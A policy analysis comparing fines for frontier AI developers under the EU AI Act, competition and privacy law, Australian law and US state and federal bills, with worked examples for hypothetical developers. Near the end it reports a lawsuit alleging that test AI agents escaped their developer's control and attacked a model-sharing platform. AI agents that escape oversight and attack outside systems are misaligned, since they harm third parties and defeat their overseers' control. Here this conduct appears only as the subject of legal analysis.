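Regulation 2026/1744 also gave the AI Office a direct role in policing products. Under the amended Article 75, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Office alone supervises two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that use a general-purpose model developed by their own provider or by another company in the same undertaking. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

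The AI Office supervises Developer A's own chatbot. If an unrelated company builds a recruitment tool on Developer A's model, national authorities supervise the tool. They also supervise some systems that would otherwise fall under the AI Office, including those connected with products under EU safety legislation, critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

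Article 75c, which the regulation added, sets out the AI Office's penalties for these systems. It uses all three tiers of Article 99, along with the lower caps for SMEs and small mid-caps, but widens the 3% tier. National authorities can use that tier only for the duties that Article 99 lists, whereas the AI Office can use it for a breach of any provision of the Act that applies to the system. This includes unlisted duties, such as the duty to support staff in learning about AI. The 3% tier also applies to a company that disobeys the Office's decisions or breaks a commitment that the Office has made binding.

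The maximum fine for misleading officials is, oddly, lower for systems than for models. If Developer A misleads the Office about its chatbot, the lowest tier applies and the cap is 1% of turnover, or $600 million. If it misleads the Commission about the model inside the chatbot, Article 101 applies and the cap is $1.8 billion. A single test result may concern both, so the maximum fine for a false answer can triple depending on which legal basis officials choose for their question.

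If a company doesn't comply, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement in addition to any fine. That money doesn't count towards the cap.

### Daily payments of up to 5%

Article 75c also introduced periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for each day that a company fails to comply. The Office can use them to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal demand for information, take corrective action, or keep a binding commitment.

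The limit on these payments is badly worded. The maximum for each day is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on its previous financial year. Read literally, "worldwide annual turnover" would allow the Office to charge 5% of a whole year's turnover every day. For Developer A that is $3 billion a day, so the first day's payment would exceed the maximum fine for most breaches, and 20 days of payments would equal a year's turnover.

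On the accepted reading, "average daily" applies to turnover as well as to income. For Developer A:

$60 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ $8.2 million a day

Older EU laws support this reading. The Digital Markets Act limits its periodic payments to 5% of "average daily worldwide turnover", and the 2002 competition regulation also uses average daily turnover. The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms use the same awkward phrase as Article 75c, but its rules for national regulators put "daily" before "turnover". The drafters of the AI Act amendments probably just copied the less careful wording.

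At $8.2 million a day, Developer A would owe about $247 million after 30 days and $1.8 billion, the equivalent of a 3% fine, after 219 days. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early was worth $400 million in profit. If defying an order to withdraw a product were worth as much each month, the daily payments alone wouldn't make Developer A obey, even though the Office would certainly know about the defiance. The Office would also need to threaten a fine, which Article 75c allows.

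The daily limit has no fixed alternative, so Developer B's maximum is about $2,740 a day. It spends that much every 29 seconds.

Article 75c covers AI systems only, and Article 101 grants no power to impose a daily charge for models, so a developer that refuses to let officials evaluate a model doesn't face one. A longer refusal can justify a larger fine, though, up to the cap. In urgent cases, the Commission can apply stronger pressure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens fining proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. For Developer A, a block on a new model could easily cost more than $8.2 million a day.

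### How the percentages compare

The table compares Article 101 and the highest tier of Article 99 with the main platform and privacy laws. The comparison is based on the assumption that each law covers both developers, although the Digital Markets Act, for instance, applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers.

| Law | Highest percentage of worldwide turnover | Fixed alternative | Developer A's cap | Developer B's cap |
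|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% | €15 million | $1.8 billion | €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | 7% | €35 million | $4.2 billion | €35 million, or €1.4 million as an SME |
| GDPR | 4% | €20 million | $2.4 billion | €20 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | None | $3.6 billion | $1.2 million |
| Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for certain repeat breaches | None | $6 billion, or $12 billion | $2 million, or $4 million |
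| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | £18 million | $6 billion | £18 million |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | 5% | A$109 million, according to one press report | $3 billion | $1 million, or A$109 million |

The UK figure for Developer A assumes that all its sales count as "qualifying worldwide revenue" under the British rules. The GDPR also has a lower tier, of 2% or €10 million, for breaches such as poor record-keeping.

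These percentages have no obvious relation to how much harm each violation could cause. The cap for mishandling personal data is a third higher than the cap for failing to assess whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The differences probably have more to do with each law's history than with the danger of the conduct it penalizes. The Digital Markets Act took its 10% from competition law, and its drafters had a handful of very profitable companies in mind.

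For Developer B, the fixed alternative matters much more than the percentage. The Digital Markets Act has the highest percentage in the table but no fixed alternative, so its ordinary cap for Developer B is less than a seventh of the Article 101 cap. Omitting a fixed sum is reasonable in a law that covers only very large companies. But a frontier AI law has to cover companies with enormous spending and small sales, so its drafters would be unwise to copy a percentage from a platform law without adding a fixed sum.

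Caps under different laws can also add up. An image generator built into a very large platform might breach both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and the combined maximum would be 13% of turnover, or $7.8 billion for Developer A. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments tells authorities to take account of final penalties for the same conduct under other laws so that the total remains proportionate, but it doesn't set a combined cap.

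### Australia's change from a fixed maximum to 5%

Australia replaced a fixed maximum penalty with one tied to revenue while the Digital Duty of Care bill was going through Parliament. The Act, passed on 25 November 2026, requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harms before they occur.

The draft the government released in September used only fixed amounts. The law firm Lander & Rogers put the maximum at 60,000 penalty units for each breach of the main duty and 6,000 for each breach of some lesser duties, such as transparency reporting. A penalty unit is a sum that Australian law adjusts for inflation, and companies usually face five times the stated maximum. The government's figure of A$109 million for a company therefore implies a unit of about A$363.

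The government needed the Senate votes of the Greens, a minor party, whose amendments raised the maximum to 5% of global revenue. For Developer A, the maximum rose from about US$72 million to $3 billion.

Press accounts differ on what happened to the fixed sum. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*, describes an increase from A$109 million to 5%, which suggests that the percentage replaced it. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) gives the maximum as A$109 million "or up to 5 per cent of global revenue", without specifying whether the higher figure applies. Developer A's maximum is the same either way, but Developer B's is $1 million if only the percentage applies and about $72 million, more than three times its annual revenue, if the higher figure applies. In the latter case, the percentage sets the maximum once revenue exceeds about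 A$2.2 billion, well above the equivalent threshold of €500 million under Article 101.

Critics objected that the law combined a high cap with an unclear duty. David Brat, the US ambassador, argued that "vaguely defined" harms backed by penalties of up to 5% would push platforms to censor lawful speech, as McGuirk reported. According to Reuters' *Big Tech could face billions of dollars in fines* (2026), industry groups had similarly warned, before the government raised the maximum, that platforms might remove too much content to avoid punishment. Because these groups complained before the percentage cap was introduced, tying penalties to revenue can't be the only cause of their concern, but a higher cap does give companies more reason to be cautious when they can't tell what the law forbids.

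The effect may be strongest in a small market. If Developer A made 2% of its sales in Australia, a fine of 5% of global revenue would equal two and a half years of its Australian sales. The developer might then restrict its chatbot there far more than the law requires, or stop offering it. The law may not last long enough to test this, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

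## How a regulator sets the actual fine under the maximum

Developer A's maximum under Article 101 is $1.8 billion, but the Commission could fine it $1.8 million, or nothing. EU regulators have published two detailed methods for choosing a figure. Competition officials start with the sales that the offence affected and check the total against the maximum at the end. Data-protection authorities start with the maximum and take a share of it. The AI Office doesn't have to follow either method, but the AI Act's fining rules draw on both fields, so the two methods are the best available guide to what it might do.

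### Competition fines start from affected sales

The Commission adopted its current competition guidelines in 2006. Under its 1998 guidelines, as the European Commission later acknowledged, fines had been too low for repeat offenders and for large companies, especially those in long-running cartels. Officials now begin with the calculation from the earlier cartel example:

basic amount = (g × S × t) + (e × S)

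S is the company's sales of the affected product, usually in the last full business year of the infringement, and g is the rate for gravity (up to 30%). The entry fee, e, is 15 to 25%, and officials can charge it for cartels and other particularly harmful infringements. The duration, t, is in years, which the European Commission now calculates from the number of days, so an 18-month cartel has a t of about 1.5.

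Officials then adjust the basic amount. *Opening the Black Box* (Van den Bosch and Bostoen, 2023) lists leading the cartel, refusing to cooperate and repeat offending among the aggravating circumstances. Mitigating ones include negligence, a very limited role and encouragement from public authorities. The guidelines cap only the increase for repeat offending. Officials can also add a sum for deterrence, again with no stated limit, if the company has very large sales outside the affected product or if its gains from the infringement exceed the fine. Without that addition, the fine might be too small to deter a conglomerate that fixed the price of one minor product.

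Cooperation can outweigh all of this, because the first company to bring enough evidence of a cartel can escape the fine entirely. Later ones can get up to 50% off, and settling the case takes off 10%. Officials apply these reductions after the cap, which helps the company. In the earlier four-year cartel example, the cap cut Developer A's fine from $7.5 billion to $6 billion. A 50% reduction then leaves $3 billion, whereas halving the fine before applying the cap would leave $3.75 billion.

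It's hard to see how an AI regulator could copy the discount that cartel members get for confessing. The discount works because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that hides a safety report usually has no accomplice outside the company, so the regulator has to rely on employees to come forward.

### Data-protection fines start from the maximum

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out a method for the national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law. It has five steps:

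1. Decide which conduct the fine covers, and whether it amounts to one infringement or several.
2. Choose a starting amount based on the seriousness of the infringement and the company's size.
3. Raise or lower it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check it against the legal maximum.
5. Check that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if it isn't.

In the second step, officials rate the infringement's seriousness as low, medium or high. Each rating corresponds to a share of the maximum fine. The table shows how these shares apply to Developer A under a 3% cap.

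| Seriousness | Share of the maximum | Starting amount for Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | Up to $180 million |
| Medium | 10–20% | $180 million to $360 million |
| High | 20–100% | $360 million to $1.8 billion |

The Board invented some cases to illustrate the ratings. An online shop that answered 5% of its customers' data requests up to three months late rates as low. A hospital rates as medium after failing to update staff permissions, which left at least 20,000 patient files open to the wrong employees. It was only slightly negligent, but the files contained health data. A telephone company passed on the details of 4 million customers for telemarketing, against the advice of its own data protection officer. It rates as high even though the harm to those customers was mostly nuisance.

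Officials may then reduce the starting amount for a smaller company. They make no reduction for companies with turnover above €500 million, because the percentage cap already reflects the company's size. For turnover between €250 million and €500 million, they can reduce the fine to as little as 40% of the starting amount or leave it unchanged. The permitted range falls in stages to 0.2–0.4% of the starting amount for companies with turnover of €2 million or less.

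This would largely undo the protection that a fixed alternative provides against companies like Developer B. Suppose Developer B commits a grave breach under Article 101, and officials choose a starting amount of €7.5 million, half its €15 million cap. Because its turnover is €20 million, officials can reduce the starting amount to between 1.5% and 10% of its value, or €112,500 to €750,000. Developer B spends €750,000 in a little over two hours. The reduction is optional, and an AI regulator that borrowed this method should not apply it to companies that spend far more than they earn.

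The Board set no percentages for the third step and warned officials not to treat its examples as precedents. Officials treat a clean record as neutral, so it neither raises nor lowers the fine. They treat ordinary cooperation the same way because the law requires it. A company that reports its own infringement may get a lower fine, unless the law already required it to report. Repairing the damage is more likely to lower the fine if the company does it before learning of an investigation. Profit from the infringement can increase the fine.

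At the last step, officials can reduce a fine if the company shows that the fine would irretrievably jeopardise its viability and cause its assets to lose most or all of their value. Weak finances alone aren't enough. Officials can also multiply a fine that is too small to deter. The Board noted that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine (p in Becker's formula) as well as its size.

### A safety report withheld for a year

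Suppose Developer A tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The law requires the company to report this to the regulator, but executives overrule their safety staff and withhold the report for a year. They expect that if they reported it, officials would delay the launch by a month, which would cost $400 million in profit. Engineers fix the weakness a few weeks after release, and the model causes no known harm.

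Officials would probably treat this as one continuing infringement. They would have good reason to rate its seriousness as high, because the executives, like the telephone company's managers, acted deliberately and against internal advice. Developer A's lawyers would argue for medium because nobody suffered, but the Board's method weakens that argument by also counting people whom an infringement could have affected.

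The table shows both ratings, each starting from the middle of its band. The 20% and 10% adjustments are invented.

| Step | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $1.8 billion maximum | 15% | 60% |
| Starting amount | $270 million | $1,080 million |
| Reduction for size | None | None |
| Profit from the breach (+20%) | +$54 million | +$216 million |
| Early repair of the weakness (−10%) | −$27 million | −$108 million |
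| Fine before the final check | $297 million | $1,188 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.5% | 2% |

The rating quadruples the fine, while the aggravating and mitigating circumstances together change it by only a tenth. Developer A's lawyers should therefore focus mostly on the rating.

Officials would then check whether the fine deters. The medium fine is less than the $400 million gain, so Developer A would still keep $103 million even if the regulator caught every breach of this kind. The high fine exceeds the gain, but with a one-in-four chance of a fine, its expected cost is only $297 million. Multiplying the high fine by 1.35 would bring it to about $1.6 billion, just enough to deter. Under the Board's method, officials can't count the same circumstance twice. They would already have raised the fine because of the profit, so they would need to justify the multiplier on another ground,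 such as the low chance of detection.

### The missing sales in a safety case

To apply the competition method to the same breach, officials would first need a figure for S. The 2006 guidelines define it as the sales to which the infringement "directly or indirectly relates", a phrase that appears in a review of the guidelines by Competition Policy International (2021). They also count only sales within the European Economic Area. Suppose the model earns $20 billion a year, $4 billion of it in that area. At a rate of 15%, and leaving out any entry fee, officials could reach very different results:

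- If they count all the model's European sales, the basic amount is $600 million.
- If they count only the month of sales that an honest report would have delayed, it is $50 million.
- If they decide that the missing report didn't affect what customers bought or paid, it is zero.

Affected sales suit cartels because the overcharge applies to every unit sold. The European Commission calls them a good indicator of the damage to the economy, and assumes that a two-year infringement does twice the damage of a one-year infringement. Sales and duration are worse measures of the danger from a hidden safety finding. The danger may be greatest in the first week, before the company has fixed anything. It may also come from a model that the company gives away or uses only internally, in which case affected sales are zero however dangerous the model is.

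The Commission has used a proxy for missing sales before. Van den Bosch and Bostoen note that it did so in a case about euro interest-rate derivatives, which don't generate sales in the usual sense. For an AI model, the proxy might be the cost of training it, which would at least produce a substantial fine for Developer B. But that cost may have little to do with the harm that a particular safety failure could cause, and the Commission would have to defend its choice of proxy in court.

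The data-protection method is easier to apply here because it needs only the company's total turnover and a judgement of seriousness. Its weakness is that the size of the fine then depends heavily on that judgement.

### The fining factors in the AI Act

Article 99(7), which covers fines for AI systems, lists ten factors that authorities should consider as appropriate:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and its consequences, taking into account the system's purpose, the number of people affected and the damage to them;
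- fines that other market surveillance authorities have already imposed on the company for the same infringement;
- fines under other laws for the same conduct;
- the company's size, annual turnover and market share;
- any other aggravating or mitigating factor, such as profits gained or losses avoided;
- cooperation with the authorities;
- the company's degree of responsibility, given the precautions it took;
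- how the authorities learned of the infringement, and whether the company told them;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently;
- anything the company did to reduce the harm.

Much of this list comes from the GDPR, so a national authority could use the data-protection method with few changes.

Article 101 lists only the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and the provider's commitments. It doesn't mention profit, cooperation or self-reporting, though Commission officials could probably consider all three when judging whether a fine is proportionate.

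The commitments are of two kinds. During talks with the Commission, a provider may have offered to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can make such an offer binding. A provider may also have made commitments under a code of practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures for complying with the Act. The article doesn't specify whether either kind should lower the fine, or by how much.

A company that carried out its commitments in good faith and still made a mistake has a fair claim to leniency. If Developer A had signed a code that required the safety report and then hidden the report, its signature would be a reason for a higher fine. The European Data Protection Board takes this approach to privacy codes. Following one may reduce a fine, and failing to follow it may increase the fine if the failure is directly relevant to the infringement. The Commission has some reason to be more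 generous, because fewer companies would sign if signing mainly exposed them to higher fines.

### No published method for AI models

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a method for calculating fines on model providers. Its July regulation on fining proceedings deals with procedure and doesn't explain how officials should choose an amount below the cap. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to fine began.

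Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, officials have five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends, which for Developer A's hidden report would be the day it handed the report over. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

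A long wait for fining guidelines would have a precedent. The Commission gained the power to fine cartels in 1962 but didn't issue general guidelines on the amounts until 1998. It didn't have to issue any, although it has to explain the fine in each decision.

Van den Bosch and Bostoen suggest that if companies could predict fines exactly, more of them might break the law whenever the gain exceeded the fine. That is a reason for a regulator to keep its method vague, but vagueness also invites accusations of bias. The Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations all accused the European Commission of using competition law for political ends. Since the leading AI developers are mostly American, a large fine with no published method behind it would probably bring the same complaint.

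Experience with competition law suggests that a published method helps outsiders check for bias but still leaves officials a lot of discretion. Van den Bosch and Bostoen analysed the Commission's cartel fines from 2006 to 2020. They found that some steps were so consistent under two of the commissioners that they amounted to a formula, and they found no clear evidence of bias against foreign companies. Yet in two car-parts cartel decisions three months apart, the Commission gave much the same reasons but applied a rate of 16% in one and 17% in the other.

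### Increases for repeat breaches

Anthropic's proposal that penalties should "escalate with repeated violations" is closest to the competition guidelines, which allow an increase of up to 100% for each earlier infringement. Infringements found by national authorities count, as do those found by the Commission, according to HFW's *A Guide to EU Commission Fines* (2012). If officials set the basic amount for Developer A's withheld report at $600 million and it had two similar earlier infringements, they could raise the fine to $1.8 billion.

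Increases for repeat offenders haven't always matched the number of earlier cartels. The law firm Fieldfisher points to a synthetic-rubber cartel case that the Commission decided in 2006, the year it adopted the guidelines. The energy company ENI had taken part in two earlier cartels and the chemicals company Bayer in one, but both received a 50% increase.

The European Data Protection Board sets no percentage for increasing a fine because of earlier infringements, but it gives more weight to those that are recent and similar to the new one. Different infringements can also count if they point to the same underlying problem, such as a habit of ignoring internal advice. In one of the Board's hypothetical examples, a sports club uses facial recognition unlawfully two years after being fined for its fingerprint scanners, and the authority raises the new fine from €2 million to €2.6 million.

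The AI Act is weaker on repeat breaches than the GDPR, which explicitly lists previous infringements as a factor. Neither Article 99(7) nor Article 101 lists them. Under Article 99(7), authorities would have to treat them as an "other aggravating" factor. Under Article 101, the Commission could perhaps treat a repeat breach as more serious, but a developer can't tell from the text how much larger the fine for a second breach would be.

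Anyone turning Anthropic's sentence into law would have to decide when a violation counts as repeated. Fieldfisher explains that in EU competition cases, the courts allow a higher fine for repetition only if the new conduct took place mostly after an earlier adverse decision. Investigations can last for years, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time, so under this rule Developer A could withhold four reports before the first decision and still count as a first offender each time. The Board's rule is stricter because the authority only has to have established the earlier infringement before issuing the new decision.

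The cap also limits how far fines can rise for repeat breaches. In the worked example, Developer A's fine of $1.188 billion could increase by only about half before reaching the maximum, while a $20 million fine for a late filing could double six times and still stay below it. A single cap therefore leaves very little room to raise fines for the most serious breaches, though plenty for minor ones. The Digital Markets Act doubles its cap for certain repeat breaches, but the AI Act has no such provision. To leave room for increases, a US law based on Anthropic's proposal would need either a higher cap for repeat offenders or first fines set well below the maximum.

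## How fixed fines compare with revenue-indexed ones

American frontier AI laws set a dollar maximum for each violation, and several bills in Congress would apply that maximum to each day a violation continues. A company's maximum penalty therefore depends on how many violations a court counts and, under those bills, how long they last, whereas under Article 101 it depends on revenue. For Developer A, the fixed fines usually total far less than 3% of revenue, but a long violation or many violations can bring the total above 3%.

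### State laws: $1 million or $3 million per violation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Section 22757.15 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a company that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

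Legislators had earlier planned a maximum of $10 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the cut among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators also dropped mandatory independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million.

The higher threshold had already made the fine much lighter for the smallest companies that could owe it. A $10 million maximum is 10% of revenue for a company at the old threshold but 2% at the new one, which is below the EU's 3%. Cutting the maximum to $1 million lowered that share to 0.2%. Neither maximum matters much to Developer A, for which $10 million is about an hour and a half of revenue and $1 million is about nine minutes.

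New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to cut those to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois set the same reduced maximums in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect in January 2027, though many of its duties start a year later. It also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a company disclosure statement, an amount Developer A earns in about half a second.

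In Massachusetts, Representative Cusack proposed a frontier AI law as an amendment to a larger bill. *Amendment #166 to H5562* sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, like California's. It would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development as well as those with high AI revenue, so Developer B could be fined, which it could not be in California or Illinois. The penalty clause provides for an injunction "or" a civil penalty, which a court might read as a choice between ordering a company to comply and fining it. The proposal had probably not become law by late October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state laws, listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI oversight.

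### Federal bills that charge by the day

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the main U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of its transparency and reporting rules, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A large developer that operates a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day.

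The penalty would be much higher for defying an emergency order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that ignored the order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations would also be crimes.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws they want to displace. In exchange, state attorneys general could sue for the federal penalties. They couldn't sue over a violation while a federal suit over it was pending, but the penalty clause has no rule for two states suing over the same violation.

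Other members of Congress have chosen different amounts:

- Senators Schatz and Warner's bill, introduced in September, allows up to $250,000 per violation per day.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.
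- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation. It sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, as MeriTalk reported.
- A bill on security testing sets a minimum of $100,000 a day for refusing to give the National Security Agency access to a model, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

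Unlike a cap, a minimum stops a court from imposing a token fine. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Hawley–Blumenthal figure as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful for Developer A, whose minimum fine for a full year of noncompliance would be $365 million, or 0.6% of its revenue. The bill also forbids deploying a model without complying, and a court order enforcing that ban would hurt far more than the minimum fine.

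### What the same violation would cost Developer A

In the earlier example, Developer A gained $400 million by withholding a safety report for a year, which avoided a delay to its launch. The table compares Article 101's cap of $1.8 billion with the penalties Developer A would face if each American law or bill required the report and a court treated the failure as a single, first violation. It also includes the higher penalties for defying emergency orders, as if Developer A had defied one all year.

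| Law or bill | Penalty | One violation lasting a year | Needed to reach $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | 1,800 violations |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | About 600 violations |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 a day | $91 million | 7,200 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day | $365 million | 1,800 days |
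| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million a day | $3.65 billion | 180 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day | $730 million | 900 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders | Up to $20 million a day | $7.3 billion | 90 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million | 1,800 days at the minimum |

Fines under the state laws would recover at most 1/400 of Developer A's gain. The FRONTIER Act's daily charge would recover much more, but $365 million is still less than the gain, so hiding the report would be profitable even if the regulator caught every case. If the chance of a fine is one in four, the expected penalty is $91 million under the FRONTIER Act, about $183 million under the AI Kill Switch Act, and $450 million under the EU's maximum.

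The state figures assume that a report filed a year late counts as one violation. SB 53 has no rule on whether each late day counts separately. Some other California laws do count by the day, such as *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5*, which covers breaches of court orders on false advertising and makes each day of a breach "a separate and distinct violation". SB 53 has no such wording, which suggests that lateness alone doesn't multiply the fine.

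Under the federal rule, which allows up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, ten times the most that New York or Illinois allows for a repeat violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggested that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan might be less stringent than the state laws because it had the same daily limit. This could be true of a failure that lasts a day or two.

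### When daily counting overtakes a percentage

Let f be the daily fine, n the number of violations and d the number of days each one lasts. The fixed fine exceeds the percentage cap when

n × d × f > r × R

where r is the percentage and R is annual revenue. With f at $1 million, Developer A has to commit one violation for nearly five years before it owes more than $1.8 billion. If prosecutors can divide the same conduct into five violations, they get there in 360 days. With 60 violations, they need only a month.

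The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. If Developer A lost control of its models 80 times and reported each incident 30 days late, a court could count 2,400 violations and impose up to $2.4 billion. If the court instead treated the late reports as one continuing failure to run a reporting system, the maximum would be $1 million for each day the failure lasted. The first reading seems to fit the text better, because the duty to report applies to each incident.

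Daily fines also keep rising for as long as the company disobeys, unlike a single percentage cap. Once a developer expects the full 3% fine under Article 101, hiding a report for another month doesn't increase that fine, but it can add as much as $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

Even so, the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer at most $300 million for defying an emergency order for 30 days, while Developer A made $400 million in profit from a month of extra sales in the earlier examples. The threat of prosecution would probably do more than the fine to make executives obey. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would total $600 million over the same period, which exceeds the profit and is enough without the threat of prosecution.

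Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire, after 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one. A company that defied one of each for its full term would owe up to $1.35 billion, assuming one violation a day. The penalty could reach the EU's $1.8 billion only if the Secretary renewed the final order, and each renewal requires a new finding of risk.

The FRONTIER Act's fixed $10 million is higher than the EU's daily payments under Article 75c, which come to at most $8.2 million for Developer A. The EU maximum exceeds $10 million once a company's annual revenue passes $73 billion.

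### The weight on smaller companies

A daily fine of $1 million would be a minor expense for Developer A but could ruin a company at the bottom of the revenue range. The table shows how soon fines at that rate for one continuing violation would exceed each company's cap under Article 101. The figures for Developer C exclude its parent's revenue.

| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of one day's revenue | Days until the total reaches the Article 101 cap |
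|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $60 billion | 0.6% | 1,800 |
| Large lab | $20 billion | 1.8% | 600 |
| Developer C | $2 billion | 18% | 60 |
| Company at California's threshold | $500 million | 73% | 15 |
| Developer B | $20 million | 1,825% | 15 |

If each company files a report 30 days late, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act is $30 million each. That is 0.05% of Developer A's annual revenue, but it is 6% of the annual revenue of a company at California's threshold and twice that company's EU cap. The Act would therefore be tougher than the EU on a smaller developer and much more lenient on the largest ones.

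The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue, so Developer B could owe $1 million a day. That is 18 times its daily revenue but only 12% of the $8.2 million it spends each day. A fixed fine is at least noticeable for a company that spends far more than it earns.

These are all maximums, so a court could impose a smaller penalty on a small company. California's section 17535.5, for instance, sets a fixed maximum of $6,000 per violation but requires the court to consider the defendant's assets, debts and net worth. However, this discretion doesn't let a court raise Developer A's penalty above a $1 million maximum.

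### Counting violations in California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because AI agents it was testing in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents carrying out the attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company misled its users and the public about its safeguards.

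The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and under nuisance law. The complaint's heading doesn't cite SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53, as the Assembly committee described it, treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state might also have been able to sue under SB 53 for a breach of OpenAI's published framework, since the complaint accuses the company of ignoring its internal policies.

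*California § 17206* (California Legislature) sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, 1/400 of the maximum under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking that amount per violation, along with court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation. The last row below uses an invented number of users.

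| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each Californian user whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The first two totals would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The third is larger than Developer A's cap under Article 101, which fines of $2,500 per violation would reach after 720,000 violations. To win a fine that large, the state would have to prove that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive and persuade the court to count each person who received them as a separate violation.

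California courts have accepted high violation counts before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising statute. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the state could count individual pieces of marketing material, such as brochures, and the total came to about 240,000.

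This way of counting suits deception better than dangerous testing. A company that misleads a million people has arguably wronged each of them, so the total rises with the number of people misled. A badly isolated test may involve one decision by a few engineers, and the number of agents that later escape is a poor measure of how careless that decision was. If 7,000 agents had joined the attack instead of 700, a fine charged per agent would be ten times larger for the same mistake. The number of agents is also a poor measure of damage, because one agent that reaches a hospital's systems could do more harm than hundreds that only look for test answers.

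Suits like this one could continue even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors say preserves generally applicable laws. A developer might then face the federal daily penalty for failing to report an incident and a state penalty for misleading the public about it.

### Predictability, simplicity and growth

With fixed fines, a company knows the amount per violation in advance, but it can hardly predict the total when the count could be 80 or a million. Under Article 101, Developer A at least knows that a fine can't exceed $1.8 billion. To make fixed fines predictable, a legislature has to define a violation as carefully as it sets the amount, for example by stating that each unreported incident is one violation and that each further day adds another.

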